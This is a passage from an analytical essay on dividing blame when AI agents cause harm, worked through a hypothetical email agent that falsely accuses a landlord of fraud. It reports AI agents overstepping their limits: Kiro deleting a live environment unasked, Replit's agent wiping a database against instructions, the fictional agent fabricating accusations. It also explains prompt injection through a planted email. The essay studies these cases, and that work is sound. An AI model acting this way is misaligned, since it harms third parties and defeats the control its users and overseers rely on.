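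Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller that people already accept some accidents for which nobody is to blame, such as the occasional collapse of a bridge whose engineers took every reasonable precaution. On that view, AI is acceptable if its makers reduce the risk of failure as far as technology allows and expose no individual to unnecessary danger. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care involves for a bridge, while people still disagree about what it involves for AI. They also object to letting engineers set the standard, since engineers may honestly believe they did enough when the public would disagree. The tenant's case supports them, because nobody has settled how much testing with unresponsive landlords a deployer should do.

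In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne rejects the idea of a harmless gap. He argues that a responsibility gap that leaves everyone unmoved makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This is right if "responsibility gap" already means that blame is missing where there ought to be some. But his argument does not establish how bad a particular gap is, or whether the feeling that someone must be to blame was correct.

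*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further and argues that people should sometimes welcome such gaps. That might be true of a medicine dispenser with one dose for two patients, since it could spare a nurse from choosing who goes without, but the tenant's agent faced no such dilemma.

### Taking responsibility without fault

Even when nobody is to blame, the landlord may still have someone to turn to. When a toddler breaks a neighbour's vase, the parent usually apologises and offers to replace it, even if she was watching him properly. Dog owners also tend to apologise and offer to help when a well-trained dog bolts and knocks someone over. They may not be at fault, but they respond because the child or dog is theirs to look after, and because the person harmed would otherwise bear the loss alone.

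*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether people could close a responsibility gap by performing a speech act, much as people make a promise by saying they promise. Nyholm, Lang and colleagues argue that those involved in using opaque medical AI should voluntarily take some moral responsibility for things they are not, strictly speaking, to blame for. They think this would make it permissible to use such systems in healthcare.

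The speech act of taking responsibility works only if the speaker is connected with the accusation and commits to something by speaking. A passer-by could not take responsibility for the accusation, because he had no connection with it. The tenant is connected with it through her request and her signature, and the companies through their product. But if the deployer said it took full responsibility and then refused to open the log or help the landlord, the responsibility gap would remain.

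A more serious problem is that people can decline to take responsibility. A decent dog owner will apologise without being forced to, but a company may calculate that silence is cheaper. One could reply that those who profit from a risky product have a duty to take responsibility for its accidents. But then the arrangement is no longer entirely voluntary and begins to resemble the legal rules that make some people pay without fault. There is also a danger that the least powerful party will volunteer first. The tenant may apologise for everything out of embarrassment, which would suit the companies.

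### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would rather prevent the gaps than fill them afterwards. They rely on an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons, "meaningful human control", in a version that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven published in 2018. Engineers usually say that a person controls a machine if her behaviour reliably causes the machine's behaviour. Meaningful human control instead has two conditions:

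- Tracking: the whole system, including the people in it, responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- Tracing: for each relevant action, at least one person involved in design, development or use understands what the system can and cannot do. The same person must also recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for its behaviour, and be capable of fulfilling that role.

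The machine does not have to understand moral reasons, because people elsewhere in the system can understand them. It also does not always need someone watching it. For example, a self-driving car in a dedicated lane with machine-readable signs might meet the tracking condition without supervision.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the first condition to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The authorities charged the operator on board, who could have intervened. But the car's behaviour also reflected Uber's plan to test unfinished features on public roads, and Arizona's wish to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore think Uber and the state authorities deserve some of the blame, at least at first sight, and owe the victim's relatives an explanation.

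The tenant's assistant failed the tracking condition. It responded to the landlord's silence and the deployer's wish for persistence, but not to the lack of any sign of fraud in the inbox or to the tenant's likely wish to get her money without starting a feud.

Tracing is harder to judge from outside. The tenant knew that people would associate her with emails sent in her name, but she did not understand the assistant's limits. An engineer at the developer may have understood those limits without ever considering the effects on landlords. Tracing requires one person to have both kinds of knowledge, and that person is most likely whoever at the deployer decided to let the assistant send emails without approval. If she knew that the model invented claims and that preventing harm from them was her job, it is appropriate to blame her. If no such person existed, the deployer can be blamed for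 releasing a product that nobody was in a position to answer for.

The theory gives less guidance on conflicts between people's reasons. The tracking condition repeatedly uses the word "relevant", but someone must still decide whose reasons count when the deployer wants the AI to persist and the tenant wants to be left alone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci present their proposal as a sketch and leave its details to future work.

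### The moral crumple zone

The tracing condition is also meant to protect people from blame for things they had no fair chance to prevent. M. C. Elish calls such a person's position a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure without having had real control over it.

*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes an outage caused by Amazon's coding agent, Kiro. In December 2025, Kiro was supposed to fix a defect in a service on Amazon's cloud. It deleted the live environment and rebuilt it without asking anyone, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because the engineer's permissions had been too broad. The company normally required two people to approve such changes, but it had never extended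 the rule to agents.

Narrower permissions would have prevented the failure, and Medsker and Virmani recommend them for future agents. Their claim that no human could have prevented it is true only once the agent had started. Amazon was therefore right that there was a human error, but "user error" attributes it to the wrong person, or at least to too few people, since somebody had granted the agent those permissions and somebody had left agents out of the approval rule.

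In another of their cases, Jason Lemkin told a coding agent from the company Replit not to touch live data, but it wiped a database with records of more than 1,200 executives. An instruction gave him much less control than a technical block on writing to the database would have. Blaming him for the agent's failure to follow his instruction would make him a crumple zone more clearly than blaming the engineer at Amazon would.

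The tenant gave no such instruction, and she did have some control. Coeckelbergh points out that automated missile defences may act too fast for any human to intervene, but the tenant's agent was exchanging ordinary emails that she could have read at any time. It is fair to criticise her for not looking. She becomes a crumple zone if the companies use that omission, or the approval setting she declined, to hold her responsible for the model's fabrications and the instruction to keep following up, which she could neither see nor change.

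### Four versions of the deposit case

Suppose the tenant had typed, "Make life unpleasant for my landlord until he pays." She would be to blame for most of what followed, because she intended to make him suffer and left the method open. Writing to a man's employer is an obvious way to put him under pressure, so she could hardly claim to be surprised. She could truthfully say she never asked for a lie, but this is a weak excuse, because someone who orders harm and sets no limits takes the risk that it will go further than she wanted. The case would be different if she had meant lawful pressure, such as a warning that she would go to court. She was entitled to ask for that, and the false accusation would again depart from her request.

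In the second version, her request is as innocent as in the original case, but she knows the agent is unreliable because she noticed that it invented a complaint in an earlier dispute with a phone company. This makes her much like the driver with epilepsy. She is accountable for exposing the landlord to a danger she knew about and could have mostly removed by reading the emails. She is still not accountable for lying, because she never meant to deceive anyone.

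It matters who knew of the danger. If only the deployer had known, the tenant would be one of the people it failed to warn. A statement in the terms of service that the assistant can make mistakes would not change this much. She might learn from it to check important facts, but not that the assistant might accuse strangers of crimes.

A culpability gap is most likely in the third version. In this version, assistants of this kind had handled millions of disputes without ever inventing an allegation or writing to an outsider, and both companies had tested theirs thoroughly. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* generally denies that there is a gap, but concedes that there may be one when the consequences are unforeseeable. The tenant would not be to blame, and probably neither would anyone else. She would still have to retract the accusation, and the companies would have to explain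 what happened and prevent a second case. They would all be taking responsibility without fault, as the parent does for the vase.

This excuse is available less often than it may seem, because a harm with new details can still be of a familiar kind. Language models are already known to invent facts, for example. After an agent publicly attacked a software maintainer in February 2026, developers also had reason to expect that an agent might attack someone who obstructed it. And when the next landlord complains, the companies can no longer say that nobody had seen such a harm before.

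In the last version, an outsider with a grudge against the landlord misleads the agent. He emails the tenant, pretending to be a former tenant, and writes that the landlord forged repair bills and that the landlord's employer should know. The agent reads the message before she does. The outsider is a human who intended the harm, so he deserves most of the blame. If nobody can trace him, the landlord has the same problem as in the chewing gum example. He can't find the culprit, but this is not a true responsibility gap because someone is still responsible.

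How much blame is left for the others depends on how the message worked. It may have contained a hidden command that the agent obeyed as if it came from the tenant, which is called prompt injection. A human assistant would not take orders from a stranger's letter, so the companies would have to explain why they let an agent that might do so read an inbox and send mail. The tenant would share the blame only if she had learned of the danger and ignored it. If the message merely contained a convincing lie, it might have fooled a human assistant too, but a careful one would have asked for evidence, or at least asked the tenant, before repeating the lie to the landlord's employer. The tenant can be criticised for leaving the agent unsupervised, as in the original case, but she now has a better excuse for the accusation, because she had no reason to expect that someone would plant it.

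## Dividing responsibility among user, deployer and developer

The tenant left the agent unsupervised, the deployer told it to keep following up, and the developer trained a model that invents claims. Each can truthfully say that the others contributed. Thompson introduced the term "the problem of many hands" in 1980 for cases like this, where a group is clearly responsible for an outcome but it is hard to say how responsible each member is.

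A trained model makes the problem worse because it combines many people's work in one product. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that a model's refusal of a request draws at once on its data, people's rankings and a written constitution. No single contributor could have produced it. Nobody could trace the accusation of fraud to one engineer's work either. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds the companies that supply an agent's tools, such as the web search that found the landlord's employer. These companies often fall outside both provider categories in the EU's AI Act, and no participant has a complete view of the risks.

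*Uncovering the gap* argues that responsibility gaps in AI are really either cases of many hands or cases in which a collective might be responsible. If people at both companies were careless, the tenant's case is one of many hands. Several people are then to blame, and the difficulty is working out how much blame each deserves.

### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in holding that responsibility does not come in a fixed amount, so the developer can be more responsible for the accusation without the tenant being less so. Suppose two assassins shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each assassin is fully responsible for the death, though neither is solely responsible.

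Compensation, however, can be divided, which may be why the mistake is so common. The landlord's lost wages are a fixed sum, so any amount the deployer pays reduces what the tenant owes. Juries sometimes set percentage shares for this. But if the deployer and the tenant both owe the landlord an explanation, each owes him a full one.

Other people's conduct can still affect how responsible someone is. If the deployer had promised to screen every message for accusations, the tenant would have had a better excuse for not reading them, because she would have reasonably relied on that promise. That excuse would be just as good if nobody was to blame for the screening's failure.

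Kiener argues that people can be answerable for a harm without being at fault, if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. He imagines an engineer, Carol, whose software makes a self-driving car speed up on clear roads but sometimes mistakes a brief break in fog for a clear road. The owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must both answer to the victims, however small their contributions. He concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a responsibility gap.

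Many philosophers would say that a person who explains herself when she is not at fault is being decent but is not responsible in any deeper sense. Even if they are right, Kiener's account shows why the tenant and the companies cannot refuse to explain themselves by blaming one another.

### Degrees of responsibility

Two people can be responsible for the same outcome to different degrees. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern propose a measure of this in *Responsibility and Blame*. A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that party. A party that is not a cause of the outcome has degree 0.

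Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0. For each voter, five others would have to switch sides, making the vote 6 to 5, before that voter's own switch could reverse the result. So k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, any of the six winning voters could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. The degrees add up to 11/6 in the first vote and 6 in the second, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

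In the tenant's case, her own review or the deployer's filter for messages that accuse someone of a crime might have stopped the email. Suppose that either safeguard would have been enough, and that both failed. If the tenant had read the email, it would not have gone out, whatever the filter did, so her degree of responsibility is 1. The deployer's is also 1, for the same reason.

Now suppose that an email stays unsent only if the filter holds it for the tenant's review and she then rejects it. The filter misses the accusation, and she has set her account to approve anything it holds. Stopping the email would have required correcting both failures, so for each of them k is 1 and the degree of responsibility is 1/2.

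The second result is hard to accept as a measure of moral responsibility. The tenant and the deployer may have been just as careless as before, yet each gets a lower figure because the other's failure made their own irrelevant. They resemble the two assassins, whom Kiener considers fully responsible. He points out that how much each assassin contributes depends partly on what causation is. Each contributes less if a cause is something the outcome depends on, since either bullet would have killed, and more if a cause is something that transfers energy to its effect.

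Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. The measure shows how close a party came to being able to prevent the outcome alone, which helps in designing safeguards, but it ignores the size of each contribution. If one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100, and either load would have broken it, each has degree 1/2. Chockler and Halpern suggest adding weights, which would change the figures to 9/10 and 1/10. (In their own version, the porch can bear 999 pounds. Removing either load would then have saved it, so by their definition each person should have degree 1, although they give 1/2.) Pounds are easy to compare, but it is unclear how much the tenant's failure to read an email should weigh against an instruction the deployer gave to thousands of agents.

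### What each party believed beforehand

Chockler and Halpern calculate the degree of responsibility as if all the facts were known. They define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected, given what it believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and none of the marksmen knows which. The man with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

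Suppose the tenant thought there was a 10% chance that the agent would draft a false accusation, and an 80% chance that the deployer had a filter that would catch it. A false accusation would then be sent because of her choice in 10% × 20% = 2% of the situations she considered possible. Her degree of responsibility is 1 in those situations and 0 in the rest, so her degree of blame is 0.02. If the deployer also put the chance of a false accusation at 10%, and knew that it had no filter and that 90% of users never read the emails, its degree of blame is 10% × 90% = 0.09.

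If these figures always used a party's actual beliefs, a party could lower its own figure by staying ignorant. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Judged by his own beliefs, he has no blame for the patient's death, but a lawyer can argue that he should have read the literature and checked the patient. A developer that never tested how its model behaves towards unresponsive people is in a similar position. The tenant's figure would also rise, to 0.1, if a reasonable user would have assumed that there was no filter.

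The expected degree also depends on when someone calculates it. Once the email has gone out, everybody knows that the agent drafted an accusation and that nothing caught it, so the expected degree rises to 1. The landlord will naturally judge the tenant by what he knows now, but she had to decide without knowing it.

### The cost of preventing the harm

Neither measure takes account of how hard the harm was to prevent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what a person did with each alternative open to her. They first calculate how much more likely her act made the harm:

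δ = max(0, chance of harm under the act − chance of harm under the alternative)

They then reduce this figure if the alternative would have cost her more:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

The extra cost counts as zero if the alternative was cheaper. Whoever makes the judgment chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of any alternative. The larger N is, the less the extra cost reduces the blame. The discount is there because people do not usually blame a man for failing to save someone when doing so would have killed him. The person's overall blameworthiness is the highest figure for any alternative.

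Suppose there is a 4% chance of a false accusation if the tenant lets the agent send emails unread. Reviewing them would cut the risk to 1% and take ten minutes. Writing the emails herself would remove the risk and take two hours.

| Alternative | δ | Extra time | Blameworthiness if N = 200 minutes | Blameworthiness if N = 2,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the emails | 0.03 | 10 minutes | 0.0285 | 0.02985 |
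| Write them herself | 0.04 | 120 minutes | 0.016 | 0.0376 |

With the smaller N, her blameworthiness is 0.0285, for not reviewing the emails. With the larger N, it is 0.0376, for using the agent at all. The formula does not determine which criticism is right, because that depends on how much her time should count.

The formula is more informative about the deployer. Suppose the deployer handles 100,000 disputes and could have built a filter as effective as the tenant's review with 1,000 hours of work. The filter would have taken 0.6 minutes of work per dispute, while the tenant's review would have taken ten. With N at 200, the deployer's blameworthiness for this one accusation is about 0.0299, only slightly more than the tenant's. But the deployer took the same risk in every dispute, so it should have expected about 3,000 additional false accusations.

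All these figures concern the risk, so they are the same for every customer who skipped the review, whether or not her agent accused anyone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation and intention as parts of moral responsibility separate from this measure, and they do not say how to combine the three. Their measure therefore can't distinguish the tenant from someone who took an equal risk because she hoped the landlord would suffer.

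### When each party expects the others to fail

Judging blame by comparing one person's options can assign almost no blame to each member of a group that causes harm together. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects that at least ten others will, so he overfishes too, and the fish die out. Each correctly believed that his own restraint would make no difference, so each has blameworthiness close to 0, although the group is clearly to blame.

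The two companies could make the same excuse. Suppose that preventing the accusation required both better training and a filter. If the developer expected the deployer not to build a filter, and the deployer expected the developer not to improve the training, neither could have reduced the risk alone.

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin with the group and ask how much its members could have reduced the risk by coordinating, and how difficult that would have been. Fishermen who share no language may have little blame because they would struggle to coordinate. Two companies that already have a contract can coordinate easily, so their blame as a group might be 0.8. To divide it, Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each member adds to the group over every order in which the members could join. Here each company gets 0.4, and the tenant, who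 could not have helped them reduce the risk, gets 0.

But under this method, the shares must again add up to a fixed total. If a third company's help had also been necessary and the group's figure had stayed at 0.8, each share would have fallen to about 0.27, even though the first two companies had behaved no better.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, raise another objection to the Shapley value: it tends to blame whoever contributes most to a task. They consider systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the others for a person. They hold the AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism responsible for any mistake the person would have avoided by deciding alone. If the person would have made the same mistake, she is responsible if the AI flagged the case, and the AI and the designer are responsible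 if it did not.

Under this rule, the deployer is responsible for the unflagged accusation even if the tenant would have approved it because she thought the agent had found evidence. That seems right, because a deployer should not benefit from a guess about what she would have done. But the rule also gives part of the responsibility to the AI, which cannot compensate anyone. And it assumes that a person is available to answer the agent's questions, whereas the tenant had declined to approve messages. The deployer can fairly hold that decision against her, though it offered her the choice.

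### Duties and the ship collision

Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022) object in *Responsibility of AI Systems* that measures of causation treat a decision as just another event and leave out the agent's motives and the norms that apply to it. These measures can show that an email depended on both a review and a filter, but not whose job it was to provide either. They also leave out who profited from the risk and who has the power to change the system afterwards.

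*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) starts from the statement "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". It distinguishes four senses of responsibility: causal responsibility, moral responsibility, liability, and the duties attached to A's role. The paper applies this analysis to a fatal collision at sea between an autonomous ship and a crewed vessel. The causes included salt damage to some sensors and omissions by several actors.

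An omission counts as a cause on their map if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the collision. This test produces a long list of causes but doesn't rank them or establish guilt. The next step is to ask who had a duty to act. If a maintenance firm had agreed to keep the sensors clean, its omission was a breach, but a passing crew that might have noticed the danger had no such duty. Even a breach is not enough for blame. If the firm gave its technician no time to clean the sensors, punishing him because he was nearest to the failure would make him a scapegoat.

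Applied to the tenant's case, the map might look like this:

| Party | Contribution | Duty | When blame is appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Wrote and sent the email | None | Never, on this account |
| Tenant | Left the emails unread | To take reasonable care over what goes out in her name | If she could have been expected to see the danger |
| Deployer | Gave the standing instruction and built no filter | To test the assistant and protect outsiders | If it knew of the danger or should have |
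| Developer | Trained a model that invents claims | To test the model and warn deployers | If it failed to test, or hid what it found |

The responsibilities in the table don't add up to a fixed total, so the developer's share doesn't reduce the tenant's. The table's weakness is that somebody has to decide what each party's duties are. A deployer could write into its terms that users must check every message, then blame the tenant for not checking. A duty that the deployer knows most users will ignore does little to protect landlords, so it shouldn't relieve the deployer of its own duties.

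*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) tries to combine duties with numbers by defining a "responsibility tensor", a table with a figure between 0 and 1 for each party, harm and dimension of responsibility. The people who set up the system choose the dimensions and record how much weight each should get. Recording the weights before anything goes wrong makes it harder for a company to choose convenient ones later, though it doesn't make them correct.

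### Responsibility as a role in a system

Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2024), in *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, assign some responsibility to machines. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they treat responsibility as a social role that encourages good behaviour and discourages bad. In their view, a machine can have this role without having a mind. They hold people responsible for designing, supervising and updating the system, and the AI responsible for carrying out its task ethically. They also want some AI systems to monitor others, because machines can act too fast for people to keep up.

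This "functionalist" view suits prevention well. A second system might have detected that the accusation had no source and held the email back, and the deployer could have used each failure to improve it. The view is less helpful to the landlord once the email has gone out, because knowing that responsibility is distributed across a network of people and machines does not tell him whom to write to. Porter and colleagues consider it illegitimate to speak of transferring moral duties to an AI, because people and companies could use the idea to escape their own duties. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues avoid part of this objection by leaving ultimate responsibility with the humans who create, deploy and regulate the systems, but they do not say how to divide it among those humans.

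### How people divide responsibility in practice

The formal measures have some support from psychology. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the degree of responsibility roughly matches how people assign responsibility. More recent studies suggest that people also consider who had real discretion.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants. The participants read about a bank's two-member lending team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and it was unclear which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, they assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. This happened even when participants imagined being the human. The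 best explanation the researchers found was that participants considered the AI less autonomous. The scenarios were imaginary and the researchers had not registered their plans in advance, but the pattern appeared in all four studies.

The effect could hurt the tenant if people see only her and the agent. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment that included the developer. In one version, a user told an AI to hack bank accounts, and the developer had ignored the results of its own security tests. Participants rated the user as more of a cause than the developer, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a version closer to the tenant's case, the user only asked the AI to obtain money, and the developer had skipped the tests. Participants then rated the developer as more of a cause than the AI, but this difference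 was not significant either. The results are too weak to rank the parties, but they suggest that people hold developers responsible when they know what the developers failed to do.

In the deposit case, most of the considerations favor holding the deployer responsible. It could have prevented the accusation at the lowest cost per dispute, it profited from letting agents run unsupervised, and it can still change the product. The developer's share depends on what it knew about its model and what it told the deployer. Thoma objects that no single policy may be reasonable for both user and designer. This makes it harder to hold them jointly responsible for the agent's persistence, but each can still answer for their own decisions. Kiener suggests that people should first approach whoever is most responsible, which here would mean the deployer. The landlord, however, has only the tenant's name.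 The tenant can answer for leaving the emails unread and tell him which company's assistant wrote them.

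## How delegating to AI changes users' conduct and other people's blame

The tenant says she only wanted her money back, but the landlord suspects she didn't care how the assistant got it. A judge deciding between them has little more to go on than a short request, an account setting and an intuition about how much blame someone like her deserves. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on what people ask machines to do when they can gain by being dishonest, and on how onlookers blame someone whose machine has done wrong. Both kinds of experiment give a judge reasons for caution.

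### Asking for dishonesty with a dial

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on what people ask machines to do for them. In the first study, 597 people in the United States watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning as many cents as the number they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

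Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways. One group wrote a rule for each possible roll. Another chose among three sets of past reports for the program to learn from: an honest set, one with some exaggerated reports, and one with only sixes. The last group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

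| Who or what made the report | What a cheat had to do | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report a false number | 95% |
| A program following rules | Write a rule that turned a roll into a higher number | About 75% |
| A program learning from examples | Choose a set with inflated reports | About 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | Turn the dial away from "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

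In a second study, with 801 people, those offered a program could choose to report for themselves instead. About half delegated, whichever kind of program they were offered, and their rates of honesty were almost the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's wish to see themselves as honest. That is hard to do while writing "if the die shows 1, report 6", but someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to state the lie. This explanation fits the dial and the examples better than the rules. The rule-writers had to spell out every false report, yet about a quarter of them cheated, compared with 5% of those who reported for themselves. The researchers had not expected this difference. Delegating the report seems to weaken honesty even when the instruction is explicit.

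Participants do not seem to have set the dial at random. Random choices would have exaggerated the dishonesty, because six of the seven positions counted as cheating. With random choices, about 14% of participants would have appeared honest, which is close to the result, but only about one in six of the cheats would have chosen maximum profit. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports that between a third and a half of them did. Participants in a separate check also mostly predicted correctly what a program would do after learning from each set of examples, so those who chose a dishonest set probably knew what they were asking for.

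This complicates the argument from derived agency. Judged only by who devised the method, participants who used the dial contributed less to the false reports than those who wrote rules, because the program worked out which numbers to change. Yet far more of the participants with the dial requested false reports. People implicitly asked for more wrongdoing when their instructions were vaguer. A user can therefore want a particular method even when the machine devised it.

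The tenant's request was vague too, but she didn't have to choose between accuracy and profit, as participants using the dial did. If the set-up screen had offered a slider from "stay polite" to "get results by any means" and she had chosen the second, the landlord's suspicion would be much better supported. Her decision not to approve messages is weaker evidence, because people also skip approvals to save time.

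### Asking in plain language

People usually instruct today's agents in ordinary sentences, so Köbis and colleagues repeated the die-roll task with written requests. Each of 390 participants wrote one instruction for a human agent and one for a language model. By the participants' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked the agent to cheat, which was roughly the rate among participants who wrote rules and far below the rate among those who used the dial. The researchers found no clear evidence that people asked the model for more cheating than they asked of the human.

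Plain language leaves room for hints, however. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Independent raters found dishonesty in 40% of the instructions, while the people who wrote them found it in 25%. Most of the disagreement was about partial cheating. The writers may have understated what they wanted, or the raters may have read greed into innocent wording, a mistake a judge could also make when reading a user's request after something has gone wrong.

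The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 human agents, who could earn a bonus by doing what the writer wanted, and to the language model GPT-4. Both nearly always obeyed honest instructions, but the human agents carried out 42% of the fully dishonest ones and GPT-4 carried out 93%.

The results were similar in a task about tax. 695 participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had an agent declare it. A 35% tax on the declared income went to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity. On average, participants wanted a human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and a machine to declare 82.9%, a small but statistically significant difference. When the instruction was to declare nothing, human agents complied 26% of the time and the machine 61%.

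Human agents often softened a dishonest order without refusing it. Köbis and colleagues found that in the tax task, people and machines given a fully dishonest request declared the whole income equally often, 35% of the time, so the human agents were not simply more honest. But 39% of the human responses hid only part of the income, compared with 4% of the machine responses. If the tenant had said she wanted her landlord ruined, a human assistant might have written something milder than she asked for. She could count on this less with software.

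The researchers also tested whether a warning could stop the models. They used three messages:

- a general one about dishonesty and fairness
- a reminder that a false die-roll report is dishonest
- an outright ban: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances"

The researchers put each warning either in the system prompt, where a deployer writes its standing instructions, or at the end of the user's request. Without a warning, Llama 3.3 carried out 79% of the fully dishonest die-roll requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each carried out 98%. GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of the warnings. The other three still mostly cheated unless the warning was a ban placed at the end of the user's request. In the tax task, the models complied less often even without a warning, and a ban at the end of the request again worked best.

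These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about the agents on sale now. A more lasting practical difficulty is that a specific ban, which worked better than a general appeal, requires the deployer to foresee the misconduct. The tests also concerned models that obeyed a dishonest user, whereas the tenant's agent invented the fraud without being asked. A warning that stops a model from obeying dishonest requests might not stop it from inventing a fraud itself.

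### Letting a machine make the selfish choice

Delegation might change people's generosity as well as their honesty. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025), participants divided $10 between themselves and a recipient. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code, although this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% chose to use ChatGPT, and they gave significantly less than the others.

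Tontrup and Sprigman found that participants with a more generous disposition were more likely to involve ChatGPT, which suggests that the previous result doesn't merely reflect selfish people preferring to use AI. Generous people presumably feel worse about keeping the money, so they have more to gain from an arrangement that eases their conscience. Participants who considered the AI more responsible were also more likely to use it.

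People can also delegate dishonesty by choosing a dishonest agent. In a further study by Köbis and colleagues, participants looked at several agents' past die-roll reports and picked one agent to report for them. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A user who chose an assistant because it had frightened landlords into paying would be expressing her wishes through that choice, even if she never typed them.

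Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this for a game in which players must contribute to a common fund to avoid a shared loss. Their common interest in avoiding the loss may explain why the result differs from that for die rolls, where a cheat gains without harming the other participants. The tenant's dispute is closer to the division of $10, because whatever she recovers comes from the landlord.

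Many people also dislike handing moral decisions to machines. In both the die-roll and tax tasks, 74% of participants who had tried all the options said they would rather do the task themselves next time. The danger is therefore greatest where a product makes delegation the easy option or hides the alternative.

### Whether a machine's mistake costs the user less

In 2017, after its rival Air Berlin went bankrupt, Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system for a rise in fares. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether people can avoid blame by delegating to machines.

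Feier and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, which showed that someone who delegates a decision to another person can sometimes shift responsibility for it, and that this is a strong motive for delegating. Later experiments found that responsibility shifted even when the person who received the decision had no real power over the outcome.

Feier and colleagues had 149 people at a German university solve ten visual puzzles. Each person then decided whether another participant's payment should depend on the decision-maker's own answers or on an agent's. For 76 of them the agent was another participant, and for 73 it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The computer picked one puzzle at random, and the other participant received extra money only if the answer was correct. That participant could add up to €4 to the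 decision-maker's pay or deduct up to €4, and had to say in advance what they would do in each possible case.

After a success, it made no significant difference whether the decision-maker had delegated. After a failure, the average rewards were as follows:

| Agent available | Decision-maker used own answers | Decision-maker delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | €0.73 | €0.83 |
| Algorithm | €0.85 | €1.30 |

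The difference in the second row is statistically significant, but the difference in the first is not. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not, in this setting, to another person. Bartling and Fischbacher, by contrast, found that people can shift blame to another person. The results may differ because the puzzles involved honest mistakes, so the human agent had done nothing that anyone would want to punish.

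The evidence for the first half is weak. The saving was about 44 cents, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance 4.1% of the time, just below the usual 5% limit. Feier and colleagues also compared delegating with not delegating separately for the machine and the person. They did not test whether delegating had a larger advantage with the machine, which the conclusion requires. They write about guilt, but they measured what other people paid, not how guilty the decision-makers felt.

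The participants did not exploit the effect. They delegated to the algorithm 56% of the time and to another person 46% of the time, a difference that was not significant. Their decision to delegate depended instead on how many mistakes they thought they had made themselves. The tenant may likewise have delegated simply because she thought the assistant would write better letters.

### Blame for a vague order

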